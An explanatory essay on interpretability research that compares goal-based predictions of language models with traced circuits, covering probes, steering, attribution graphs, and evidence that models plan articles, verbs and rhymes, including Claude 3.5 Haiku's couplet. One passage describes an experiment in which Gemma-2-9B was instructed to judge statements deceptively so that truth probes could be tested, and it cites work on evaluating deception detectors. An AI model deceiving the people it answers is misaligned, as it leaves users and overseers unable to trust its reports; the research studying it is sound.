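# Mental-state predictions about language models and the circuits later found: rhyme planning and multi-step reasoning

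## Two ways to predict a language model: by its goals and by its circuits

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, and this training sets the billions of numbers that make up its network. Users tend to describe a model as they would a person, saying that it planned its rhyme or worked out which state a city was in before naming the capital. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability describe the same behaviour as a calculation, in which activity in one part of the network raises or lowers activity in another. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define their field as the study of how a model computes its output, rather than which outputs it gives. Since 2025 researchers have been able to compare a few everyday mental descriptions with mechanisms traced inside the models, chiefly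 for two small tasks, writing rhyming verse and answering questions that need an unstated middle step.

### Three stances toward a chess computer

Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) gives a standard philosophical account of predicting something by its goals. It describes three strategies an opponent might use to predict a chess-playing computer's next move. An opponent taking the physical stance uses the actual state of the hardware and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but people mostly take this stance when something has broken, such as when the computer is flooded. An opponent taking the design stance knows the program and follows its instructions, assuming that every part works. An opponent taking the intentional stance ignores the hardware and the program, credits the computer with the goal of winning and with information about where the pieces are, works out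 the best available move, and predicts that the computer will make it.

Of Dennett's three stances, the intentional stance takes the least effort and is the riskiest. A prediction from the program fails if the machine malfunctions. A prediction from goals fails then too, and also when the program is too poor to find the best move. Dennett treated the choice of stance as a practical matter. The intentional stance suits someone playing against the computer, the design stance suits its programmer, and the physical stance suits someone repairing it. In 1971 he already thought the best chess computers were too complicated for even their designers to predict without the intentional stance.

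Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) set the strategy out in steps. The predictor treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act to satisfy those wants in light of those beliefs. Dennett also went further than before, concluding that anything for which this method yields many reliable predictions is a believer in the fullest sense. Philosophers still dispute whether a believer must also have the right internal causes.

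Suppose a user gives a language model the line "The baker rose before the light" and asks it to complete a rhyming couplet. The model's goal is then to write a second line that rhymes and makes sense. It can see that the first line ends in "light", and it has been trained on so much writing that it ought to know which words rhyme with that. A person good at writing verse would aim for an ending such as "night" or "white", so the model's second line should end with a word like that, and the words before it should lead there naturally. Anyone can make this prediction in a few seconds without knowing anything about the network.

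Couplets are an easy case for predicting a model by its goals. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, write that knowing two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions often allows a good guess at the third. An observer of animals can usually assume the desires (food, safety, a mate) and infer the beliefs from what the animal does. A language model's desires are uncertain, and its apparent beliefs shift with the wording of the prompt, so the observer may be missing two of the three. When the prompt asks for a rhyme, the observer can infer both from the request.

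There is also some direct evidence that attributing beliefs to language models helps predict what they do. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked a range of models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three domains, one of which was screening patients for chronic kidney disease. Some questions called for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. For each case, they used some of a model's answers to estimate a single number, its supposed degree of belief, and used that number to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. The result covers yes-or-no facts and has no bearing on verse. Because Smolin and Wilder worked only from answers, it also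 doesn't show what inside a model makes its answers predictable in this way.

The couplet also doesn't show when the model chose its rhyme. A model that chose "night" before starting the line could write the same verse as one that found a rhyme only at the last word. We can only tell them apart by examining their internal computation.

### How a language model writes

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the whole calculation again. A ten-word line takes at least ten rounds. The model has no draft of the line to consult while it writes, so if the end of a line influences the middle, the influence has to run through the model's internal activity. (Many current models first write out working notes, known as a chain of thought,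 where a draft could sit in plain view. The experiments on rhyme and two-step questions concern what happens without such notes.)

Internal activity means the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. For every token in the text the model holds a long list of numbers, and this list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, processes the information within each position, using a large collection of simple units called neurons. Both parts add their results to the list and leave the rest of it standing, which Barez and colleagues write as

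$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the list after attention has added to it but before the MLP has. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position to compute the probabilities for the next token.

Because the components' contributions add up, researchers can ask how large each one is. Attention reaches back to earlier positions, so the model can still use what it computed at the end of the first line while it writes the second. It could therefore prepare a rhyme early, though this doesn't show that it does.

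### Information that is present and information that is used

Single neurons are poor units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are units or directions in the model's internal activity that tend to be active for one recognisable concept. A direction is a fixed pattern of proportions across the list of numbers that represents this activity. Researchers label a feature after reading passages that strongly activate it.

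The labels are human judgements, and some are wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found mistakes in their own labels for two-digit addition, where they could check a feature against every possible problem. They had thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They also wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during" and searched for a feature active on all of them, but found none. One human concept may correspond to many narrower features, which the researcher then has to group by hand.

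A probe starts with a concept the researcher has chosen. The researcher records internal activity from many runs, labels each run by whether it has the property of interest (for example, the statement was true, or the line went on to end in "night"), and trains a simple classifier to predict the property from the activity. If the classifier does well on new runs, the information is present in the part of the network where the activity was recorded. The model may still not use that information in its own calculation, just as the warmth of a computer's case roughly indicates how hard the machine is working but plays no part in the computing.

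To find out what a model uses, researchers change its internal activity and observe the output. In steering, they add, suppress or inject a feature or direction during a run. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used suppression to measure how much the information present in a model can differ from the information it uses. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model, to be deceptive while judging factual statements true or false. They then broke the direction of an existing truth probe into features. Some of these features mattered to both the probe and the model's answer, and others only to the probe. Removing between 16 and 54 of the shared features flipped 13 to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of probe-only features flipped 6%, and removing the same number of random features flipped 1%.

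When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% for shared features against 8.5% for probe-only ones. They had picked the shared features partly because the answer was sensitive to them, so the larger effect is not very surprising. The smaller effect is more informative, because it means that features that weighed heavily in a working truth probe had fairly little effect on the model's answers.

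Steering also has weaknesses. Steering too strongly garbles the output, which then provides no evidence about the feature, so Tiwari and colleagues interpreted a flip only if the model still gave a well-formed "True" or "False". Successful steering shows that a direction can change the behaviour, but not that it is the model's only representation of the concept, as Barez and colleagues point out about a well-known direction that controls whether models refuse requests. Failed steering is also ambiguous, because other parts of the network may compensate for what the researcher removed.

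Activation patching replaces some of a model's activity with activity from another run, instead of changing it arbitrarily. A researcher might run the model on one first line ending in "light" and another ending in "day", then copy the activity at a chosen place from the "light" run into the "day" run. If the second line now ends in "night", the copied activity influences the rhyme. It could represent the sound or a candidate word, or it could be an earlier signal that leads to either.

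*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that probing and patching gave different results in vision models that count objects. At certain positions in the final layer, a probe could recover the count accurately, but patching them no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer at positions where probes recovered little about the count. Both tests were therefore needed to learn which positions affected the answer and what information they held.

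### From a transcoder to an attribution graph

Researchers use probes and patches to examine places and concepts they have already thought of. An attribution graph lets them search more widely, by showing in a diagram which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. They use the graph to propose a circuit, the set of internal parts and connections that produces a given behaviour.

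The first step is to train a transcoder, an auxiliary network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input while only a small share of its own units, called features, are active at a time. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Training penalises both the distance from the real MLP outputs and the total activity of the features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token. It still had a normalised reconstruction error of nearly 22%.

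Next, the researchers replace the MLPs with the transcoder to make a replacement model. For a small 18-layer research model, the replacement's top next token matched the original's on half of a varied set of prompts. The test was hard because Ameisen and colleagues left out prompts on which the original was more than 80% confident. Agreement can be much higher on narrower tasks. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on the paper's own set of prompts.

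Half is too low for explaining individual outputs, so the researchers make a corrected copy for each prompt they study. At every position and layer, they add an error term equal to whatever the transcoder missed, and they fix the attention patterns at the original model's values. The corrected copy then reproduces the original's output exactly, but only on that prompt.

The graph comes from this copy. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the strength

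$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

that is, the activity of the source times the weight connecting it to the target. Working back from the output, an algorithm discards whatever contributed little. The default settings remove about nine nodes in ten and lose about a fifth of the explained behaviour. A researcher then labels what is left and groups related features.

In one example, *Circuit Tracing* examines the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the 18-layer model continues with "basketball" at 65% probability. The graph had two main routes. One ran from the words "plays" and "sport" to features for naming a sport, and the other ran from Jordan's name to features for basketball. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed either group of features in the original model, the effect was large on "basketball" and comparatively small on the other group, as expected of two parallel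 routes.

### Why the graph is only a hypothesis

Returning to the original model is the most important part of the method, because the graph describes the substitute. The error terms guarantee that the substitute's output matches the original's, so the match is no evidence that the two work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve at a single point, which is exact at that point and becomes less accurate farther away.

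For example, on an analogy prompt about Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features passing activity along. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but it misrepresents the causes if the original model builds up the signal in stages.

A larger limitation is that the method holds attention patterns fixed, so a graph can show what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. When asked to choose the year in which the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly picked option B. The graph traced this answer to a feature active on the correct option, but did not show how the model had singled out 1945. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since extended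 the graphs to explain attention patterns.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs' hypotheses on many pairs of features. They compared the influence the graph assigned to the first feature over the second with the measured effect on the second of removing the first, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made matching changes in the original model and the substitute model. The two responded in broadly similar ways one layer later, but discrepancies accumulated over later layers, so a single link in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain of links.

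Some successful tests are weaker evidence than others. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper that applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) hold activity fixed up to a chosen layer when they intervene, so agreement with the graph's direct links before that layer is automatic. They put most weight on changes in the model's output, which the method cannot fix in advance, and they settled their labels and groupings before measuring effects. They also report that graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from these successes. A published circuit is therefore good evidence that a mechanism operates on a particular prompt, but poor evidence of how common the mechanism is. Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, has collected replications and extensions that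 Anthropic worked on with other groups, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

A prediction from goals and a traced circuit can concern the same line of verse. Someone who treats the model as a poet expects the rhyme to shape the line. In one couplet by Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" active before the model began writing the line that ends in that word. This matches the prediction, but part of the match may come from the labels, because the people who label features use the same everyday vocabulary as the people who predict from goals. Interventions help, because whether suppressing a feature changes the ending doesn't depend on the feature's name, but they don't settle whether "plan" is the right name for what the researchers suppressed.

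## What planning means, and how it differs from information about later words

Whether "plan" is the right name for such a feature depends on how planning is defined. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the most demanding definition. Under it, a model is planning only if it has an internal representation of a particular later word or concept, and that representation causes the model both to write the word at least two tokens later (forward planning) and to write something beforehand that suits the word (backward planning).

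A model given the line "The baker rose before the light" might continue "and lit his ovens in the dead of night". If a representation of "night" is active at the end of the first line, and suppressing it changes the couplet's ending, the model planned forward. If suppressing it also changes "in the dead of", which few words other than "night" can follow, the model planned backward too. A model that planned only forward would represent "night" while writing the second line but choose the earlier words without regard to it, so "night" might not fit at the end.

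Hanna and Ameisen describe planning as reasoning about which actions lead to a goal, and in what order, but their two conditions for it are weaker. A model meets them if one early representation influences both the final word and the words before it. The model doesn't have to compare alternatives, order steps, or commit to the word in the way some philosophers think a human intention requires. The advantage of these conditions is that researchers can test them by changing the representation and reading the output.

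Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, use the same two terms a little more loosely. Forward planning means forming an early representation of some property of the later word, such as the sound "-ight". Backward planning means using that representation to produce the words in between. They call planning successful if the representation causes the later word and the words in between make that word more likely. The second condition can be tested by deleting the first line and the final word, then letting the model finish what remains. It should complete "And lit his ovens in the dead of" with "night" even without a first line to rhyme with.

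In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) distinguish a weaker notion of planning from a stricter one. A place in the network holds a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can predict the coming rhyme word from it much better than from other positions. It is a "causally active planning site" if replacing the activity there with activity from a run with another rhyme redirects the output towards that other rhyme. The stricter notion covers only forward planning, since it leaves out the words in between. A model that improvises its rhyme at the last moment would also respond if the activity at "light" were replaced with activity from "day", because this changes the word it has to rhyme with. A successful replacement at the line break, which has no sound of its own, is better evidence that the model prepared something in advance.

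### Later words that a probe can read

Before 2025, most evidence that language models look ahead came from reading their internal activity. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) studied GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York". Pal and colleagues tested whether the activity at "in", which the model uses to predict "New", also contains information about "York". They copied this activity into a run on an unrelated prompt, which they had trained to draw out such information, then supplied "New" and checked the next prediction. Across 1,000 test cases, this prediction matched the original model's choice more than 48% of the time at the best layer, compared with 20% for a table of common word pairs. When the model was more than 90% confident of its next token, the match rate rose to 95%.

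Pal and colleagues didn't call this planning, and there is little reason to. "York" follows "New" so often in sentences about places that activity that helps the model predict "New" will also carry a good deal of information about "York". In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activity at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict six properties of its response. These included the response's length, the number of steps in a solution and which animal would appear in a story. The probes beat chance on all six. Dong and colleagues treated any such success as "response planning", but left open whether the activity influences the response.

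Hanna and Ameisen object with the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. From the activity at "4", a probe could predict that 10 will come three numbers later. But the model only needs to add two each time, and may have no representation of 10 until it gets there. *Before the Choice* (2026) lists several ways such information can turn up in a model's activity. The model may represent general relations in its environment, it may have worked out the consequences of its options, or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct the answer, as the probe could in the counting example by doing the arithmetic itself.

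Even an intervention could mislead here. If a researcher changed the activity at "4" so that the model wrote 8 next, the following numbers would become 10 and 12, but only because the model read the 8 and continued from it. A test for forward planning therefore has to show that at least part of the effect on later words doesn't depend on the words written in between.

Hanna and Ameisen repeated that experiment to see whether the animal in a story passes a causal test. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing an animal. On Llama-3 8B, one of the models Dong and colleagues had used, their probes predicted the animal well, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 at nearly every layer. They then replaced all the activity at the prompt's last token with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The story switched to that animal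 in under 10% of cases, and usually the animal didn't change, although Llama-3 responded more than the other models.

The patch covered only one token, so a model could have chosen its animal again by attending to the earlier sentence. The result therefore shows that activity at the end of the prompt rarely determines the choice, but the model may still make an early choice elsewhere. Another reason to doubt backward planning is that in one continuation, "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", the words before "fox" would suit a cat or a squirrel just as well.

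Probes are still useful for finding places worth testing, because information about distant words isn't present everywhere. On ordinary text, Ma and Rui found that a probe's accuracy fell steadily with distance, and eight tokens ahead it was no better than guessing from word frequency. How far ahead the information reaches also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information early activity shares with later tokens. On artificial grammars, the shared information was mostly about the next few tokens. On path-finding problems, where a wrong early step can make the goal unreachable, the activity also carried a good deal of information about much later tokens.

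### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Developers train language models to predict the next token, but the models' activity also carries information about later tokens. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) offers two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help it predict the next token but will help with later ones. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what helps it predict the next token, and this happens to help with later ones too.

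Training can reward pre-caching because later positions attend to earlier ones. The gradient, which determines how training adjusts the network, is a sum over pairs of positions:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the prediction error at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ stands for the network's parameters as it uses them at position $i$. Terms with $j = i$ improve the prediction at position $i$ itself, while terms with $j > i$ change what the model computes at position $i$ to improve later predictions. Wu and colleagues trained a model without the $j > i$ terms, which they call myopic training, and measured how much worse it was.

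The first experiment used a task that favours preparation. The model reads a series of random numbers. At some positions, it has to output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous numbers, and at the others it repeats the current number. The sum is much easier if the model has already computed each sine when it read the number. With sums at 30% of positions, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not far below the 1.26 from always answering zero. A network of this kind can therefore learn to pre-cache when the task requires it.

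The results were different for natural language. A small GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached an error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use any earlier activity had an error of 5.33, so nearly all the benefit of the earlier text was available without pre-caching. However, in a series of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, myopic training increased the error more as the models got larger. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do, and that pre-caching becomes more important in larger ones.

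In a newer study, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained tiny models on simple children's stories and found a much larger gap, 2.53 against 3.29. Probes for parts of speech and other grammatical properties worked about equally well on both kinds of model, so pre-caching seems to matter for keeping a story coherent but not for simple syntax.

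Rofin and colleagues also studied the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, removing one feature at a time and comparing the effect on the next prediction with the effect on all later ones. Features that mainly affected later predictions were less useful than the others for reading up to five tokens ahead. If pre-caching explained why probes can read later words, those features should have been the most useful. Rofin and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the look-ahead comes from breadcrumbs rather than implicit planning.

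That conclusion holds for ordinary text on average, but a model could still plan in the few places where a rhyme or a grammatical rule makes planning useful. Pre-caching also isn't the same as planning, since the stored sines are pre-cached but aren't a plan to write anything in particular. Conversely, a representation of a later noun could help a model choose the very next word. Myopic training would reward that representation, so Wu and colleagues would count it as a breadcrumb, but it would also fit Hanna and Ameisen's definition of backward planning.

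### From "is Austin" to "an accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen illustrate the difference between their two conditions with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might represent Austin as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the representation wouldn't affect the next word, which would be "is" whatever the capital was called.

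In the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound of a noun that the model hasn't written yet. Hanna and Ameisen assembled 458 descriptions of this kind, covering professions and everyday objects, of which 105 called for "an". They put one completed example before each description and recorded which article each of five Qwen-3 models chose. Qwen-3 is an open family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the five models had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters.

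Every model chose "a" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, which means little because "a" is the more common article. In the cases that needed "an", the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters never wrote it. The 4- and 8-billion models sometimes did, the larger more often than the smaller, and the 14-billion model did in more than 80% of cases. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the right article, the models generally went on to produce the expected word, so the smaller models' failures weren't simply due to an inability to find the noun.

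Attribution graphs suggested how the larger models succeed. When the 14-billion-parameter model reaches "is", features for "accountant" are already active, and they activate other features that promote "an". The accountant features seem to represent the word in any setting, not only when the model is about to write it. To test their role, Hanna and Ameisen collected features that were active at "is" and that either directly promoted the expected noun or responded most strongly to ten passages of which at least half contained it. They set these features to zero where the model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one.

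Suppressing the noun's features made "an" less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely. Neither had much effect on "a", probably because a model can write the more common article by default. Boosting the noun's features helped the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, while boosting randomly chosen features didn't, so these models already had some working connection between the noun and its article. Far fewer of the noun's features were active on the examples they got wrong than on those they got right. Their failures therefore seem to come at least partly from representing the noun too weakly.

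Most of the accountant feature's influence on "an" must pass through intermediate features, such as those that promote "an", rather than go directly to the output. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while holding all other features at their original values, which left only the direct path from the noun's features to the output. The effects became much smaller, and boosting now did harm about as often as good. A direct push towards "an", perhaps learned because the two words so often occur together, would also satisfy their definition, which doesn't specify a route, but it would be a much poorer example of working back from a goal.

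These interventions measured the article, so they are evidence about backward planning. In a separate experiment, Hanna and Ameisen found evidence that the same features can also produce the noun. When they boosted the features in the middle of unrelated children's stories, the models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. Whether the noun features affect the article evidently depends on the setting, and a model that prepares for "accountant" after a definition may not do so in a story.

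### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested the same dependence without transcoders, which let them cover 23 models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart", and wrote questions that suggest one or the other. To turn an eye question into a heart question, they added a steering vector to the model's activity at a single token near the end of the question:

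$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{heart}} - \bar{x}_{\text{eye}})$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activity at that token over the training questions for each noun. If the model plans its answer, this should change both the noun and the article before it.

Steering made the target noun more frequent, and the articles shifted in the predicted direction in all 23 models. When a question strongly suggested its own answer, though, steering recovered only part of the target noun's usual frequency. Maar and colleagues suspect that the model spreads the answer over several positions and layers. They also used the layer and token where steering worked best for each model, so the results are closer to the maximum effect of a single intervention than to its typical effect.

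Maar and colleagues report planning from one billion parameters upwards, while Hanna and Ameisen found consistent success only at 14 billion. The two tests set different standards. The steering test shows whether intervening on the model can change its choice of article at all, whereas the recall test shows whether the model produces "an" without steering, despite its bias toward "a". Qwen-3 4B could pass the steering test and still usually fail the recall test.

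The steering vector is also less specific than a set of features. Questions about eyes and questions about hearts differ in everything associated with their answers, possibly including a signal to say "an" or "a". A vector built from the difference could change the article through that signal alone, without using a representation of the noun. Maar and colleagues have broader evidence, but the feature experiments are stronger evidence that the noun causes the article.

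### Is "an accountant" one long word?

The model might store "an accountant" as a single unit, in which case writing "an" would be like writing the first syllable of a long word and would not count as planning. Hanna and Ameisen address this possibility with a task in which the verb depends on a calculation. A typical prompt says that there were five dogs and four went away, then ends with "Now, there". The model should continue with "is 1 dog", but it should use "are" if more than one dog remains.

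The results were much the same as for the articles. The two smallest models failed on "is", the 4-billion-parameter model scored just below chance, and models with 8 billion parameters or more were always right. All of them could do the subtraction, but the small models wrote "there are 1 dog", with the correct number after the wrong verb. In the larger models, features for the number 1 activated features that promote "is", and changing the number features changed the verb, again mostly indirectly.

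A model is much less likely to have stored a phrase such as "is 1 dog left" as a unit than "an accountant". But it might still have stored the pairing of "is" with 1, since the two always go together in this task. Larger Qwen-3 models do link them closely. When Hanna and Ameisen forced these models to begin with "is", the models tended to write 1 even where the arithmetic gave another number.

Maar and colleagues ran a similar task on Gemma 3 27B. They contrast planning with improvisation, in which the model finds the right verb without representing the answer. On questions whose answer was 3, they steered the model towards 1. If steering affected only the verb, any change in the number would have to come from the "is" the model had just written. They therefore added "is" to the prompt by hand, without steering, and the model never answered 1. On one prompt about lost keys, the steered model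 wrote "is" in 93% of runs and gave 1 as the answer in 58%. On that prompt, the vector must have carried information about the number itself.

The evidence is thin beyond that prompt. Across all the test questions with answer 3, steering produced "is" in 9.4% of cases and the number 1 in 9.0%, and the keys prompt may account for much of this. Steering from 1 to 3 changed the verb to "are" in 53% of runs but never changed the number to 3. If the model were improvising, we would expect a vector to change the verb without changing the answer, as this one did. Maar and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, which seems right.

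Results in other languages are mixed. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, as in the English "three loaves of bread", and the right one depends on the noun. Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten such sentences and swapped the noun features between them. This produced the expected measure word in about 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models. Allowing only direct effects roughly halved the success rate. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, the models chose the less common "la" less than 60% of the time when it was needed, and few features for the coming noun were active. Hanna and Ameisen infer that models learn planning one kind of task at a time. In rhyming couplets, the same Qwen-3 models showed little backward planning.

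## How Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before writing the line

The best evidence that a language model can plan a line of verse, both forward and backward, comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In an experiment published in March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model finished a couplet, then changed its internal activity to see what affected the result. Hanna and Ameisen later based their two conditions for planning on this experiment, and Ameisen worked on both papers, so we should expect the experiment to fit the definition. The individual results vary considerably in how much they prove and which of the two conditions they support.

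The prompt consisted of the heading "A rhyming couplet:", the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and a line break. The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", taking the most likely token at each step.

### Where each hypothesis puts the circuit

The second line had to make sense after the first and rhyme with it. A model could improvise, writing "His hunger was like a starving" without preparing for the ending and only then finding a word that fits. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the circuit this would require, which the researchers expected to find. Two parallel paths would lead to the last word, one for sense and one for rhyme. The first might promote the names of hungry animals, such as "wolf" and "rabbit", and the second might promote words that sound like "grab it", such as "habit"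 and "rabbit". The model would write "rabbit" because both paths support it.

Under the planning hypothesis, the model represents one or more possible endings for the second line before it writes that line's first word. The natural place to do this is the newline token between the two lines, because by then the model has processed the whole first line, including the sound it has to match, and has written none of the second. Activity at the newline should then affect the last word of the second line and, if the model also plans backward, some of the words before it.

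A model could also plan only forward, preparing a shortlist of rhyming words at the newline but not using it until the last word. Experiments that measure only the last word can't rule this out, so it is just as important to test whether the shortlist affects the middle of the line.

### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues first built an attribution graph for the word "rabbit". An important part of the circuit lay on the newline. The path to the rhyme had four steps:

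1. Features active on "it", at the end of the first line, activated features for rhyming with sounds such as "eet", "it" and "et".
2. These sound features activated features for possible endings, including "rabbit" and "habit", on the newline.
3. The features for possible endings activated other features at the end of the second line, which promote "rabbit" as the next token.
4. These last features raised the probability of "rabbit", and the model wrote it.

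The full graph also contains features for words with an "ab" sound, as in "grab". This may explain why the candidates included "rabbit" and "habit", which rhyme with both syllables of "grab it".

The graph shows the sound features activating both "rabbit" and "habit". Since "habit" has nothing to do with carrots, the carrot in the first line can't be the whole explanation for why the rabbit features were active. It may still be why the model chose "rabbit", because carrots and rabbits often appear in the same texts. Anthropic describes the candidates as words that rhyme and suit the topic.

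Hanna and Ameisen observe that the features on the newline, like the accountant features in Qwen-3, seem to represent the word itself. These features don't appear to be a special kind used only for planning. A rabbit feature counts as part of a plan here because it is active before the line begins and influences the line.

The graph leaves out the causes of attention, so it doesn't show how the model determined that the line was about to end and that it should now use the information about "rabbit". The circuit also has a late feature, active just before "rabbit", that makes that token less likely even though it promotes the fragments "ra" and "bit". Lindsey and colleagues often found similar features in other circuits. They suspect these features regulate the model's confidence but are unsure of their exact role.

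### Changing the last word

To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues intervened in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. In the first set of tests, they changed the activity at the newline and measured the probabilities for the last word, while keeping the rest of the line fixed. They suppressed the candidate words and the sound features, and injected other words and sounds. These changes strongly affected the last word.

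This is good evidence for forward planning because the experiment left the rest of the line alone. Unlike in the counting example, the model received the same words each time, so the effect had to reach the last word through the model's internal activity.

Suppressing the rabbit features at the newline led the model to end the next line with "habit". If the model had been improvising, choosing its rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, this should have made little difference. "Habit" was the other candidate in the graph, and it still rhymes, as expected, since this test did not change the sound features.

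Perrigo's TIME article *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that when the researchers suppressed the sound feature instead, the line ended in "jaguar". This still made sense, since a jaguar can be starving, but it no longer rhymed. The model had switched to another rhyme when one candidate was suppressed, but it lost the rhyme when the sound was suppressed. Together, these results support the order of steps in the graph.

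In the third test, the researchers injected a feature for "green" that they had found in a separate poem. The feature is normally active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. According to Anthropic, the model then wrote a sensible line ending in "green". This is stronger evidence than the change to "habit", because a model that picked its rhyme at the last moment might well have produced "habit" without intervention. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it" and has no obvious connection with hunger, so the injected feature must have determined the ending.

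How much this reveals about the model's normal behaviour depends partly on the steering strength. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out that the study doesn't document the strength used for the poems. Strong enough steering could override a rhyme check that normally influences the last word. In another experiment in the study, Lindsey and colleagues injected synonym features at six times their natural level to make the model produce synonyms instead of antonyms, and the output changed only once the strength reached about four times that natural level. If the "green" injection needed a similar strength, it shows that activity at the newline can control the ending, but not that a feature at its ordinary level would do so alone.

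This objection applies less to the suppression tests, because they act on features that were already active. It still applies in part, because the researchers often suppress a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, which pushes the model away from the concept instead of only removing it.

Lindsey and colleagues take the two active candidates as a further sign of planning. In their view, the model was considering several alternatives, not just predicting its own future output, and favouring one alternative over the other changed what it wrote. The evidence for that effect on the output is good, but "considering" is a stronger description than the evidence requires, because two features can be active at once without any process that compares them. The model also hadn't clearly settled on "rabbit" at the newline, which fits slightly awkwardly with Jacopin's description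 of planning as committing to an ending before writing the line. Hanna and Ameisen's definition doesn't require such a commitment.

### Steering at one position at a time

To test whether positions other than the newline also matter, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" while injecting "green" at each token in turn. Each time, they measured the probability of a different last word. The intervention had an effect only at the newline.

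Jacopin divides the claim behind this result into three parts:

- The intervention works at only one position.
- That position is the newline, well before the rhyme.
- Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

The result supports planning because the only position where the intervention works comes before the whole line. If that position had been the token just before the rhyme, the intervention might only have made "green" more likely as the next token, which would be compatible with improvisation.

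Injecting the "green" feature was more informative than suppressing the rabbit and habit features. The rabbit and habit features were active only on the newline, so suppressing them elsewhere would not be expected to have an effect. The "green" feature wasn't part of the model's own plan at any position, so the researchers could fairly compare the effects of injecting it at different positions. Injecting it immediately before the last word had no effect, although it should have worked best there if it promoted the word "green" directly, with nothing in between to weaken it. The most likely explanation is that the model uses information from the newline when it chooses the rhyme, and that a word feature has to be there to influence the choice.

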